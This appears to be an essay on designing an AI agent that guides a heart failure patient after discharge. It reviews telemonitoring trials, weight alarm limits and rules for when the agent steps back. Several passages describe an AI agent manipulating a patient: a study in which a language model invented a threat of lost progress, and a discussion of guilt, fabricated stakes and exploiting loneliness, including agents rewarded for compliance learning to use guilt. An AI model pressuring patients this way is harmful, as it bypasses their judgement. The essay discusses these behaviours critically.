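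The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa, the second of four risk classes, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent "notified body" must then assess the software, and the maker must submit any substantial changes to that body. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee them effectively. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications under the Act. A European maker therefore has the same reason as an American one to include both roles, and the conditions for moving between them, in the first application.

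## Directing the patient in the first weeks after discharge

The agent's first task is to turn Joan's discharge plan, which is four pages of tables, abbreviations and a nurse's handwriting, into a list of actions, each with a time, a limit and someone to ring if something goes wrong. The agent can misread the plan, or the plan can already be wrong, for instance if it still lists a tablet that the ward stopped on Wednesday.

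The nurse therefore checks the list before the agent sends its first instruction. She confirms the drugs and doses, the readings that should raise an alarm, any limit on fluids, the date of the first appointment and a phone number that someone will answer at the weekend. Anything she can't confirm stays off the list until a doctor settles it. Joan leaves on a Friday, so the check has to happen before she goes. Otherwise the agent will spend the weekend giving her firm instructions from a plan that nobody has checked.

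### Daily checks, teaching and missed steps

*Current status and global trends in self-care among patients with heart failure* (Stromberg, 2026) divides self-care into maintenance, monitoring and management. For Joan, maintenance means taking her tablets and watching her salt, and monitoring means weighing herself and looking for swelling. She can do most of this by following a timetable. Management means responding to symptoms when they appear, which takes judgement she has had no chance to develop. In the first weeks, the agent should ask her for facts ("Are your ankles more swollen than yesterday?") and leave the nurse to interpret them.

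Teaching starts in hospital. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) reports the BEAT-HF trial, in which a nurse took patients through a booklet written for people who struggle with medical text. She used the "teach-back" method, in which patients explain the point in their own words and the nurse goes over whatever they got wrong. An agent can do the same with one question a day. It should not accept "yes, I understand" from Joan as an answer, since most people say that to end the call.

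The agent then reminds Joan of each task at its scheduled time, and again if she doesn't tick it off. If she still doesn't respond, the agent has to work out why. She may have skipped the tablet, taken it and forgotten to tick the box, or let her phone go flat. The older automated system in the Tele-HF trial, described below, gave patients a reminder call after two days without contact. That is too long in the first week at home, when a missed morning weight should lead to a phone call the same day.

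When the agent escalates a weight reading to the nurse, its message should also include the week's trend, any missed doses and what Joan said about her breathing. The nurse must acknowledge the message, and if she doesn't within an agreed time, the agent contacts the next person on the list.

### Weight and symptom limits

The usual alarm limits for weight gain come from guidance for patients. Under European heart failure guidelines, patients should act on a sudden gain of more than 2 kg in three days. The American Heart Association asks them to report a gain of two to three pounds (about 1 to 1.4 kg) in 24 hours, or five pounds (about 2.3 kg) in a week. If Joan gained 400 grams a day, she would pass the American weekly limit on the sixth day without reaching the European one, so her clinic might reasonably use both.

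The agent should tell Joan to contact the clinic the same day if she has new or worsening breathlessness or swelling in her legs or belly, needs extra pillows at night, or wakes up short of breath, whatever her weight. It should do the same if she is dizzy and her weight is falling, which can mean that the diuretic is removing too much fluid. If she has chest pain, fainting or severe breathlessness at rest, the agent should tell her to call 911 without asking more questions first.

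Weight is a poor warning signal on its own. Ong and colleagues cite studies with implanted pressure sensors in which weight tracked the pressure inside the heart poorly and did not reliably predict a relapse. Weight also sets off many alarms. In BEAT-HF, 18,531 of 221,211 readings crossed a limit, or about one alarm a week for every patient in the monitored group. A nurse with 200 such patients would have about 200 alarms a week to check.

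A clinic can learn more from the same readings by combining them, as Lin and colleagues suggest for missed doses and rising weight. Joan's clinic might add a rule to alert the nurse the same morning if a missed water tablet is followed by a gain of half a kilo, even though neither alone would justify a call. Nobody has validated this rule, so the clinic would have to count its false alarms and adjust it.

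### One week of messages

The invented week below starts the morning after Joan comes home. Her first weight on her own scales becomes the baseline, since hospital scales may differ from hers by a kilo.

| Day | Weight | What the agent sends | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 68.0 kg | "Please weigh yourself now, before breakfast, and enter the number. The nurse will compare the rest of the week with it." | Joan enters the weight and takes her tablets. |
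| Sunday | 68.1 kg | "Suppose the scales showed two kilos more on Wednesday. What would you do first?" | Joan says she would ring her daughter. The agent gives her the clinic's number to ring first. |
| Monday | 68.2 kg | "Your nurse will ring between ten and eleven. Please have your tablet boxes beside you, because she will go through them." | The nurse finds one old box and has Joan put it away. Joan now answers Sunday's question correctly. |
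| Tuesday | 68.2 kg | "Your water tablet isn't ticked off. If you haven't taken it, please take it before two o'clock. It's a nuisance on a day when you have to go out." | Joan is on the bus to a blood test and misses the cut-off. The agent repeats the plan's rule: do not double tomorrow's dose. |
| Wednesday | 68.9 kg | "Your weight is up 0.7 kilos and you missed a tablet yesterday. The nurse has both facts and will ring this morning. Please take today's tablet now." | The nurse hears nothing worrying and leaves the dose alone. |
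| Thursday | 70.3 kg | "How many pillows did you sleep on?" Then: "Your weight has risen quickly and you needed more pillows, which can mean fluid is building up. The nurse is ringing you now. If your breathing gets much worse, call 911." | Joan used three pillows and normally uses one. The cardiologist sees her that afternoon and raises her dose for three days. |
| Friday | 69.4 kg | "Your weight is down 0.9 kilos. Please take the new dose the cardiologist gave you yesterday, before two o'clock." | The nurse rings to check for dizziness. |

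An app with only the standard limits would have sent no alarm on Wednesday. By Thursday, either the overnight rise of 1.4 kg or the three-day rise of 2.1 kg would have triggered one. But the agent played only a small part on Thursday, because Joan stayed out of hospital thanks to a nurse who answered the phone and a cardiologist who had a free appointment. In much of the evidence on remote monitoring, the results depend on whether clinicians are available to respond like this.

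### Whether close follow-up keeps patients out of hospital

No published trial appears to have tested an AI agent running this whole procedure. The closest evidence comes from trials in which nurses and doctors monitored heart failure patients remotely, using simpler technology to collect the data.

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports disappointing results from Tele-HF, a trial that randomly assigned 1,653 people recently hospitalised with heart failure to usual care or to an automated telephone line. Patients assigned to the line rang it every day and used the keypad to answer questions about their weight and symptoms. Staff at their cardiology practice reviewed the answers on weekdays. They had to contact anyone whose answers were flagged and record what they did in response. After 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had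 died or gone back into hospital, compared with 51.5% of those receiving usual care.

One in seven of the monitored patients never called. Among those who did, 90.2% called at least three times a week at the start, and 55.1% did by week 26. Chaudhry and colleagues chose practices that were keen to take part, paid them, and followed up with them when they failed to document a response, so an ordinary clinic would probably have done no better.

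BEAT-HF tried to fix these weaknesses with teaching before discharge, wireless scales and blood pressure monitors, and nine coaching calls from a nurse over six months, weekly in the first month and monthly after that. Among 1,437 patients with a median age of about 73, readmission rates within 180 days were 50.8% with the programme and 49.2% without it. Fewer monitored patients died in the first 30 days, but Ong and colleagues traced the difference to deaths before discharge, which the programme can hardly have prevented.

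The BEAT-HF nurses worked in a call centre that had no direct link to the practices treating the patients. If a patient's symptoms worried them, they urged the patient to contact her doctor and notified the doctor themselves. The programme monitored patients closely, but the treatment they received was often incomplete. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* points out that patients were on relatively little heart failure medication, with only 19% taking one of the main recommended types of drug.

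Visiting patients at home doesn't guarantee success either. In the MIGHTy-Heart trial, patients who received home care from community paramedics had no fewer readmissions than those who received a single phone call from a nurse 48 to 72 hours after discharge, according to ConsultantLive's *mighty heart mobile integrated health offers no benefit in heart failure readmissions*.

The German trial TIM-HF2 had a better result. It enrolled 1,571 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure within the past year, and measured the share of days they lost to death or to unplanned hospital stays for heart problems. The *Guideline of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology on Telemedicine in Cardiology* (2019) reports that patients lost 4.88% of days with remote management and 6.64% with usual care, or 17.8 days a year against 24.2. The death rate from any cause was 30% lower with remote management,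 though the confidence interval ran from 4% to 50%.

In TIM-HF2, the equipment was backed by a telemedical centre with heart failure specialists and nurses on duty day and night. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* describes it as a "virtual emergency department". *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure* credits the result to daily review, a response plan set in advance and quick changes of treatment when a patient got worse. In Tele-HF, by contrast, a bad reading on a Friday evening could go unreviewed until Monday.

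The largest recent success is TIME-HF, a trial of a programme in which trained nurses worked with physicians, counselled patients and followed them through a phone app. It randomly assigned 22 hospitals in India, with 1,507 patients whose hearts pumped weakly, to the programme or to usual care. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that patients in the programme had an 84.0% chance of surviving two years without a hospital stay, compared with 79.4% in usual care, and that deaths fell by 22%. The trial's protocol, *Team based collaborative care model, facilitated by mHealth enabled and trained nurses* (Jeemon, Bahuleyan and colleagues, 2023), specified an open-label design, so everyone knew which hospitals had the programme. That could have influenced decisions about admission, but it is a less convincing explanation for fewer deaths.

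Having a clinician act on the data is only part of what makes monitoring work. The first TIM-HF trial had the same kind of round-the-clock centre as its successor, and its patients used their equipment faithfully, yet it found no effect on deaths. Many of the patients may have been too stable to benefit, because the trial accepted people whose last heart failure admission was up to two years earlier.

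ALLEVIATE-HF is more troubling, because it tested something close to the delegated diuretic rule that Joan's cardiologist might sign. *Risk-Based Nurse-Managed Personalized Heart Failure Interventions* (Butler, Kahwash and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 711 patients received an implanted heart monitor with software that detected rising risk. In half of them, an alert led a nurse to start a diuretic plan written for that patient. The nurses acted promptly and by protocol, but patients did no better. The researchers compared the groups with a "win ratio", which pairs patients from each group and counts who fared better, so a figure above 1 would have favoured the alerts. The ratio was 0.79, a difference that chance could explain, and 1.02 after they corrected for an imbalance between the groups at the start. Heart failure events and cardiovascular deaths were, if anything,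 more frequent with the alerts. Serious harm from the intervention itself was rare.

In TIME-HF, better drug treatment suggests a different reason for success. After two years, 37.3% of its patients were taking all four recommended types of drug, compared with 22.1% in usual care. These drugs reduce deaths even if nobody checks the patient's weight each morning. The app may have contributed less than the headlines suggest. In *Nurse-led care at Sree Chitra slashes heart failure deaths* (Unnikrishnan, 2026), Jeemon said that patients new to the app learned to use it within three to four months, by which time Joan's most dangerous weeks would be over.

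Reminders don't have the same effect on prescribing. *Assessing a multicomponent quality improvement strategy for chronic care of cardiovascular diseases* (Prabhakaran, 2026) describes another Indian trial, which tested a package that included text reminders, care coordinators and decision support for doctors. The package raised the share of heart and stroke patients who said they took their medicines from 82.3% to 90.9%. It did not increase the use of recommended drugs for heart failure, although the trial was too small to be conclusive for patients with that condition.

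Across 32 trials with 13,294 patients, *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* found inconsistent effects on deaths and heart failure readmissions. A clinician who can change treatment is probably necessary but not enough, and getting the patient onto all the recommended drugs probably matters at least as much as noticing mornings when she is worse. A clinic that gives Joan a directive agent and changes nothing else should expect a result like Tele-HF's. The agent would be more useful if it also told the cardiologist, weekly if necessary, that Joan left hospital on two of the four recommended drugs and that nobody has yet decided about the others.

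### Automated calls for atrial fibrillation

Trials of automated conversation after discharge are most advanced in atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Sydney of a system that phoned patients up to seven times over six months. The system recognised speech and followed a decision tree, so it was much more rigid than an agent built on a current language model. It taught patients about their condition and asked about symptoms and medicines. If an answer was worrying, a researcher called the patient within 24 to 48 hours, with clinical follow-up if needed.

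The trial, CHAT-AF, randomly assigned 82 patients to the calls and 21 to usual care. On a quality-of-life scale from 0 to 100, the group with the calls ended 2.08 points better off, with a confidence interval from almost 8 points worse to 12 points better. The researchers had planned for 385 patients, so this result is very weak evidence either way. Scores rose by 7.1 points in the group that got the calls and by 5 points in the control group. Patients completed four of the seven contacts on average and called 88% of those useful.

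Recruitment stopped early because another organisation bought the company that supplied the calls. The researchers had enough warning to prepare, and they finished the programme by text message and email. A patient who has relied on an agent for three weeks to tell her when to take her tablets would be much worse off if it disappeared, so a clinic should have a backup plan that includes at least a printed schedule and a nurse's phone number.

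A larger successor trial, CHAT-AF-S, aims to recruit 480 patients and will measure quality of life after three months. *Conversational artificial intelligence HeAlth supporT in Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management (CHAT-AF-S)* (Laranjo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes six automated calls and 30 educational text messages, with a call from a health counsellor within two days of an alert. The trial should show whether automated calls make people with atrial fibrillation feel better, but not whether they keep heart failure patients safe in the first weeks. Joan's Thursday reading also needed a response in less than two days.

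### Being firm without being controlling

A directive agent gives a lot of orders, and how it phrases them affects whether Joan experiences them as help. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is the most useful account of this. It holds that people keep up a behaviour better when they have come to endorse it than when they do it to avoid guilt or disapproval. Meeting three needs supports that endorsement: a sense of choice, of competence, and of connection to the people involved.

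The theory is compatible with giving instructions. In *Facilitating Internalization* (1994), Deci and colleagues asked students to do a dull task, watching for dots of light on a computer screen, and varied how the experimenter introduced it. They gave some students a reason for the task, acknowledged that it might be boring, or used words that conveyed choice instead of pressure. Students who got more of these supports were more likely to continue the task later, when nobody was asking them to. Weighing yourself every morning is also a dull task set by someone else, although Joan has much more at stake than the students did.

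Joan's messages can use the same elements. "You must weigh yourself before breakfast" becomes "Please weigh yourself before breakfast, because food and drink change the number." The second version is just as firm about what she has to do and when. Any choice has to stay within the instruction, where the plan leaves room for it, such as getting the reminder by text or by voice, or taking the tablet at eight or at ten. The choice should also be real. "Would you like to weigh yourself now?" doesn't offer a real choice if the nurse will ring when she doesn't, and Joan will notice that within a few days.

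The agent can acknowledge reluctance in a few words, as it does in Tuesday's message about the bus. It shouldn't try to argue her out of the feeling ("It only takes a minute!"), praise her like a child, or use threats or guilt. "Patients who skip tablets end up back in hospital" may be roughly true, but sending it to a woman whose tablet is one hour late frightens her about a risk that the delay barely changes.

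*A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis et al., 2021) pooled 73 studies of health programmes based on that theory. The programmes brought small-to-medium improvements in health behaviour and small ones in physical and psychological health. By the usual convention, a small effect is 0.2 of a standard deviation and a medium one is 0.5. With effects in that range, between 58% and 69% of people in a programme would do better than the average person outside it, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect. Behaviour improved more where people felt more supported and acted more for their own reasons, but increases in motivation from pressure or guilt were not linked to greater improvement.

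The gains are modest, and the programmes dealt with health behaviour in general, not the first week after a heart failure admission. Better wording will not make up for the lack of a cardiologist. But it takes almost no effort, and it may keep Joan from spending two months resenting the agent, which would help if the two are to plan together later.

### How far the agent may push

Joan will eventually say no. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) examined how a language model responds when a patient refuses. They had ChatGPT play a robot that fetches an elderly patient for physiotherapy, and scripted the same four replies from the patient each time. The patient first wasn't in the mood, then still wasn't up for it, then had a painful knee, and finally seemed to have the flu. The researchers generated 14 versions of the conversation, varying what the model knew about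 the patient and the personality it was told to adopt.

In every version, the agent stopped trying to persuade the patient once they mentioned flu. Its response to simple reluctance varied much more. After the second refusal, it strongly recommended the session in four versions and offered a way out in four others, and in many it asked what the problem was. Its response to knee pain also varied, but it usually suggested that an adapted session might help, although nobody had told it this. In one version, it warned that skipping the session might set back the patient's progress, although its instructions contained nothing about progress.

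The study used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so it is a poor guide to how often today's agents would do the same. Clinics could still usefully copy its method, because scripted patient lines of increasing seriousness quickly show whether an agent's persistence depends on the patient's reasons or on incidental details of the prompt.

Physiotherapists and caregivers in the team's earlier research thought that an agent should try three times before giving up, and should not persuade at all where that could cause physical harm. Three attempts are reasonable for someone who comes to the door once before a session. But Joan's agent is there every morning, and three attempts a day would add up to 270 in ninety days, which could wear her down. For a routine step, a better limit is one reminder and one follow-up that gives the reason and asks what is in the way, after which the agent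 stops for the day. If the refusal matters clinically, as with the water tablet, the agent tells the nurse, who can try herself.

Heart failure also makes it hard to tell illness from reluctance. If Joan says she can't be bothered to get up and weigh herself, she may be fed up, or she may be exhausted because fluid is building up again. The agent should ask about her breathing and sleep before treating her reluctance as a motivation problem.

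A limit on pushing the patient matters more now that language models are very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to make real donations. The study did not look at patients taking tablets, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, Joan is tired and frightened, and her agent can draw on weeks of her conversations. In a second part of the physiotherapy study, 27 people rated a selection of the scripts and found the agent more convincing when it knew the patient's age and former job. A clinic can't assume that Joan would notice such pressure or be able to resist it.

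Reminding means telling Joan again about a step she has already accepted, for example, "It's ten o'clock and your water tablet isn't ticked off." The agent adds no argument for the step, and she can switch the reminders off.

The agent can legitimately persuade the patient by giving her a reason to do something she is inclined not to do. The reason must be true, relevant to the decision and stated no more strongly than the evidence allows, and the agent must accept her answer. For example, it can say, "You gained 0.7 kilos after Tuesday's missed tablet, so today's matters more than usual," because she can check both facts and still refuse.

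The agent manipulates the patient when it influences her by bypassing her judgement. It does this if it invents progress she might lose, tells her how upset her daughter would be, hides the option to skip, or keeps asking until she gives in. A true statement can also be manipulative if the agent chooses it because it will frighten her.

A developer who is unsure about a message can ask whether it would still work if the agent told Joan why it had chosen those words. It would if the agent said, "I mentioned your weight because it rose after the missed tablet," but not if it said, "I mentioned your daughter because you give in when I do." The same test applies to personal information. The agent may use Joan's choir practice to time a reminder, but it may not use her loneliness to make her comply.

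Escalation needs particular care, because "If you don't weigh yourself, I'll have to tell the nurse" is both accurate and a threat. It sounds less like a threat if the rule is explained before Joan goes home and applied the same way every time, and if the agent then reports it as plain information: "There's no weight for today, so the nurse will ring this afternoon, as agreed." Developers also have to be careful what they reward, because an agent trained to maximise ticked boxes will learn to use guilt if guilt gets boxes ticked, even when instructed not to.

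## Deciding when to step back and when to step in again

In her first two weeks at home, Joan weighed herself on 13 of 14 mornings, usually within ten minutes of the agent's message. The swelling in her ankles has gone down and the nurse is pleased. But Joan's record covers only what she does when the agent prompts her, so it doesn't show whether she would keep weighing herself if the agent eased off.

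Lin and colleagues leave the timing open. A clinic could pick a date, wait until the patient's condition is stable, or wait until she has shown that she can do the task herself.

### A date, a stable condition or shown ability

A date is the simplest trigger. In the E-INH trial, nurses called heart failure patients often for the first six months and less often for the next twelve (Healio, 2023). Everyone knows such a schedule in advance, and nobody can put off the change indefinitely. But six months is too long for some patients and too short for others.

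We can't tell from the trial whether six months was a good choice, because the trial compared the whole programme with usual care. According to *Longer-Term Effects of Remote Patient Management Following Hospital Discharge* (2023), 60.7% of patients in the programme had died or gone back into hospital by 18 months, compared with 61.2% in usual care. At ten years, 64.0% of the programme's patients had died, compared with 69.6% in usual care, a difference that could be due to chance.

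Trials that followed patients after remote support ended have also had conflicting results. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* notes that the benefit in TIM-HF2 was no longer detectable a year after the programme stopped, while in another trial, TEN-HMS, there were still fewer deaths after a year. A date is more useful as a deadline for staff. By day 28, for example, someone at Joan's clinic should have to review her case and record why the agent is still directing her.

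Cardiology services already use stability to decide how closely to monitor patients. *Structuring telemonitoring in heart failure care in The Netherlands* (Jansen, Otterspoor and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme at seven Dutch teaching hospitals with an "unstable" and a "stable" protocol. Patients leaving hospital start on the unstable protocol and measure their weight, blood pressure and heart rate from Monday to Friday. They can move to the stable protocol, with measurements at least once a week, when they are on the best drug treatment they can tolerate, their fluid is under control and their diuretic dose has stopped changing. They move back if they get worse. Heart failure nurse specialists decide on each move.

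This is close to the two-way switch that Joan's agent needs, although the paper describes the programme's design and reports no outcomes. The programme's criteria, however, combine clinical stability with ability. To count as stable, a patient must also know how to spot worsening symptoms and manage herself adequately. That is reasonable caution when a hospital is deciding how often to check a patient's numbers. But if an agent used the same criteria to choose its role, a patient whose cardiologist was still increasing the dose of one of her drugs would keep being told to weigh herself, even if she had been doing so unprompted for weeks.

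The most direct reason to withdraw help with a task is that the patient has shown she can do it. But a patient can be very good at weighing herself and still be retaining fluid.

### Stability, ability and willingness

The clinic therefore needs to assess three things separately.

| What to assess | Question | Best evidence | What it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Is her condition settled? | Weight, symptoms, blood tests, recent dose changes | How closely clinicians watch her |
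| Ability | Can she do this task without a prompt? | What she does when no prompt comes | How much the agent prompts and explains |
| Willingness | Does she want to take the task over? | Her own answer, which may change | Whether the agent steps back |

If Joan's weight stays steady only because of the morning reminders, she is stable but hasn't shown she can manage without them, so the agent could start testing whether she needs them. A retired nurse who went home the same day might know every rule in the plan while her kidneys were still reacting to a new drug. She would need frequent blood tests and a clinician's attention, but she wouldn't need the agent to explain what a diuretic does. A third patient might be stable and capable but prefer to have the reminder. If the agent combined stability, ability and preference into one "readiness score", all three patients could get the same score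 and be treated the same way.

Ability also differs between tasks. Joan may weigh herself reliably long before she can tell ordinary tiredness from tiredness that is a warning sign. The agent could then stop prompting her to weigh herself but keep asking about her breathing.

Knowing what to do is also different from doing it. In *Evidence-Decision-Feedback*, Cohn, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a classroom agent called Copa that keeps one record of what students can explain and another of how well they perform the task. They tried it with 33 pairs of high school students building physics simulations. As students' task scores rose, Copa asked fewer questions to check their understanding and more often pushed them to extend their work, though these relationships were only moderate. Joan could likewise answer every teach-back question about weight gain correctly and still forget to weigh herself.

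### Keeping the safety floor

The agent can reduce its prompts, but the monitoring and escalation rules must stay in force. Fluid can build up even when a patient has good self-care skills, and if she gets worse, she may become too tired or confused to use them.

Haynes, Tancredi and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death*, found a pattern consistent with this among 538 of the monitored patients in BEAT-HF. For each extra day that patients weighed themselves in a week, their rate of emergency visits, hospital admissions or death was 10% lower the following week, and their death rate alone was 19% lower. They compared each patient's weeks with that patient's other weeks, so the result doesn't simply reflect careful people being healthier.

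Haynes and colleagues doubt that the weighing itself protected anyone. Patients who stop weighing themselves may also have stopped taking their tablets, or may feel too weak to get on the scales. Either way, a missed reading is a reason to ask how the patient is. They recommend alerts for changes in adherence as well as weight. If the agent stopped tracking missed readings once Joan became "independent", it would lose one of its better warnings.

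A cardiologist can still change what the floor requires, for example by deciding in month five that weekly weighing is enough, as the Dutch protocol allows. That is a clinical decision about Joan's heart. The agent should never relax the floor by itself just because Joan has become good at following it.

### Questionnaires and their limits

Several validated questionnaires measure how well patients manage, and it would be convenient if a score on one of them could determine when the agent should step back.

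The Self-Care of Heart Failure Index measures how often patients monitor themselves and follow treatment, how they respond to symptoms, and how confident they are. *The association between physical symptoms and self-care behaviours in heart failure patients* uses version 6.2, which scores each part from 0 to 100 and treats 70 or more as adequate for the first two. Separate scores are useful because a patient can do well on routine tasks but badly on responding to symptoms. The European Heart Failure Self-care Behaviour Scale is shorter, with 12-item and 9-item versions. *Arabic translation, cross-cultural adaptation, and testing measurement properties* tests both in Arabic.

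The Patient Activation Measure is broader and covers people's knowledge, skills and confidence in managing their health. Its usual version has 13 items and gives a score from 0 to 100. *Patient activation and self-management in patients with coronary heart disease* divides these scores into four levels, with the highest starting at 67.1. The scoring method is proprietary. *The minimal clinically important difference for the patient activation measure* cites 5.4 points as the smallest change that mattered in a group of kidney patients, so a clinic should give little weight to a rise of two or three points.

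The measure is least precise for highly activated patients. The agent would need it most for them, because they are the patients for whom a clinic would be considering less support. *Measuring patient activation*, a study of a version read aloud to patients, found that scores crowded towards the top on every item and were more error-prone among highly activated people. *The Patient Activation Measure-13 (PAM-13) in an oncology patient population* could not confirm that the items measure a single underlying quality. The item that patients most often left blank was about whether they know what each of their medicines does, which Joan's nurse would particularly want to know.

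All three questionnaires also depend on what patients say about themselves. Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2014), in *Self-reported recall and daily diary-recorded measures of weight monitoring adherence*, compared what 216 heart failure patients said about weighing themselves with the weights they recorded in diaries. After a year, 85% said they weighed themselves at least daily, but only 50% had returned diaries with weights for at least 80% of days. Patients who reached that 80% had 63% fewer heart failure admissions than the rest, after adjustment for other differences. Patients who said they weighed themselves daily had no fewer admissions than those who said they didn't.

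Healthier people may keep better diaries, so the diaries don't prove that weighing prevents admissions. But they do suggest that a daily record is better evidence than an answer given at the end of the year. A questionnaire could still help at Joan's monthly review. If she scored badly on confidence despite a perfect record, the nurse would know to ask about it.

### What reminders hide

The clinic wants to know how often Joan would weigh herself without a reminder, but even a perfect daily record shows only how often she does so with one. Weighing herself on 13 of 14 mornings is equally compatible with a firm habit that no longer needs the phone and with no habit at all. Another month of reminders would not show which is true.

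Recent experiments on AI help show how far the two can diverge, although none involved patients. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that had the answers, and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip problems without penalty, so the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

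In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of that gap may be due to how Liu and colleagues chose whom to include. They excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI's answers would have kept some weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they selected people by a test taken before the AI was available. The AI group then solved 71% of the problems and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

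How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they later solved problems without it. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems by themselves, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

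*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal in an earlier school trial by Bastani and colleagues. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in maths practice but 17% worse in an exam without it.

These results justify testing how Joan manages without help, but they don't show that reminders will make her dependent. Liu and colleagues studied sessions of about 15 minutes, tested people immediately afterwards, and gave them little reason to care about the answers, whereas Joan has a strong reason to care. A reminder also differs from an answer because she still has to get on the scales, and doing so every morning may build a habit.

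Research on medicines supports that possibility. *Habit Strength, Medication Adherence, and Habit-Based Mobile Health Interventions*, a systematic review, found a strong correlation between habit and taking medicines as prescribed. *INcentives and ReMINDers to Improve Long‐Term Medication Adherence (INMIND)*, a pilot trial in Uganda for people starting HIV treatment, used text messages to keep patients' attention on building a pill-taking routine. It found promising early improvements in habitual pill-taking but no effect on the amount of virus in patients' blood.

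The agent's early reminders should therefore tie the task to a cue that will still be there when the reminders stop. "Please weigh yourself when you've put the kettle on" gives Joan a cue in her kitchen, whereas with "It's 7.30, please weigh yourself" her only cue is the phone.

### The contingent shift rule

Teachers face a similar problem, since too much help may hide what a learner can do and too little may leave her stuck. Under the contingent shift rule from tutoring research, the tutor gives more support after the learner fails and less after she succeeds.

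Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built this rule into CoMeT, an AI tutor for short programming tasks. CoMeT divides each task into the decisions that the program depends on, such as whether a bus fare surcharge applies before or after a discount. It then keeps track of two things, which decisions remain open and how much help it is giving:

- *U* is the set of decisions still open, and *c* is the set that the learner's latest turn settles. After each turn, *U* becomes *U* − *c*.
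- *r* is the level of help, starting at 1. The variable *τ* equals 1 if the learner's turn resolved the difficulty she was getting help with, and 0 if it did not.
- If *τ* = 1, *r* returns to 1. If the tutor gave help and *τ* = 0, *r* becomes *r* + 1. Otherwise *r* stays the same.
- *R* is the number of attempts the tutor makes before it gives way. In CoMeT, *R* = 3.

At level 1, the tutor names the decision and points to where the answer lies. At level 2, it adds a specific hint, and at level 3, it works through a similar, smaller problem. If *r* exceeds *R*, the tutor settles that decision for the learner, removes it from *U* and continues with the rest. Keeping *U* and *r* separate lets the tutor reduce its help when the learner is making progress but has not yet settled the decision.

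In the experiment, 131 adults did three Python tasks, each with a different tutor: the contingent tutor, an unrestricted tutor that answered whatever people asked, and a question-only tutor that gave answers only if the learner gave up or had been stuck for a set number of rounds. The contingent tutor gave the full answer in 6.1% of sessions and the question-only tutor in 16.0%, while the unrestricted tutor wrote the complete program in 59.5%. Learners found the contingent tutor more frustrating than the unrestricted tutor but less frustrating than the question-only tutor.

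The contingent tutor reduced its help 551 times. Of the 515 reductions that Hou and colleagues examined, only 282 came after the learner answered the tutor's question. Before many of the others, the learner had pasted in a corrected plan or program, and before some, the learner had just said that everything was fine. Of the decisions still open when the tutor reduced its help, it later had to settle 28.8% of those the learner's last turn had been about and 40.3% of the rest. How much the learner wrote made little difference.

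The experiment shows that a system can raise and lower its help in response to what someone does, without giving them the whole solution. But it took place in one sitting, and Hou and colleagues did not test whether people could program better afterwards, so it doesn't show that this kind of help makes anyone more independent a month later.

### Where the tutoring rule breaks down

CoMeT can wait for a failure because a failed program harms nobody. The learner sees an error message and tries again. If Joan's agent withheld help until she had missed three water tablets, it might learn a lot about her memory, but she could end up back in hospital.

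The agent can test whether Joan will do a task unprompted by waiting to see if she misses it, but only if someone can correct the mistake before it does harm. This works for weighing, because a reminder an hour later still produces a usable reading if she hasn't had breakfast. Failing to respond to a sudden weight gain could harm her before anyone corrects it, so the agent has to rehearse the response with invented cases, as it did when it asked Joan what she would do about two extra kilos. For some tasks neither approach is safe enough, and the agent should keep prompting.

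CoMeT also starts with the lightest help and returns to it after a single success. Joan's agent starts by directing her closely, and one good morning is poor evidence that she no longer needs this. Since withdrawing help too early can be more dangerous than keeping it for another week, the agent should require more evidence to step back than to step in again.

CoMeT's response to reassurance would be the most misleading thing to copy. When learners said only that they were fine, the tutor later had to settle 20.4% of the decisions still open, compared with 30.3% after a full explanation. The first figure is based on only 49 decisions, but it suggests that taking learners at their word was safe enough there. Joan can feel fine while fluid is building up, so the agent still needs to know her weight, whatever she says.

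### A two-way rule for daily weighing

No trial has tested the following example rule. Joan gets up at about seven and has breakfast at nine. For her first two weeks at home, the agent reminds her to weigh herself at 7.30. At the start of week three, once she and the nurse have agreed to try it, the agent drops that reminder for 14 days and sends one at 8.30 only if no weight has arrived.

A weight entered before 8.30 counts as an unprompted success. If Joan needs the backup, the day counts as a miss for this purpose, even though she then weighs herself and the nurse gets the reading. If no weight has arrived by nine, the nurse calls that morning, as before. The trial protocol *Improving medication adherence in diabetes type 2 patients* describes a similar arrangement for tablets, in which patients get a text message only if they haven't opened their electronic pill dispenser within a period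 they chose.

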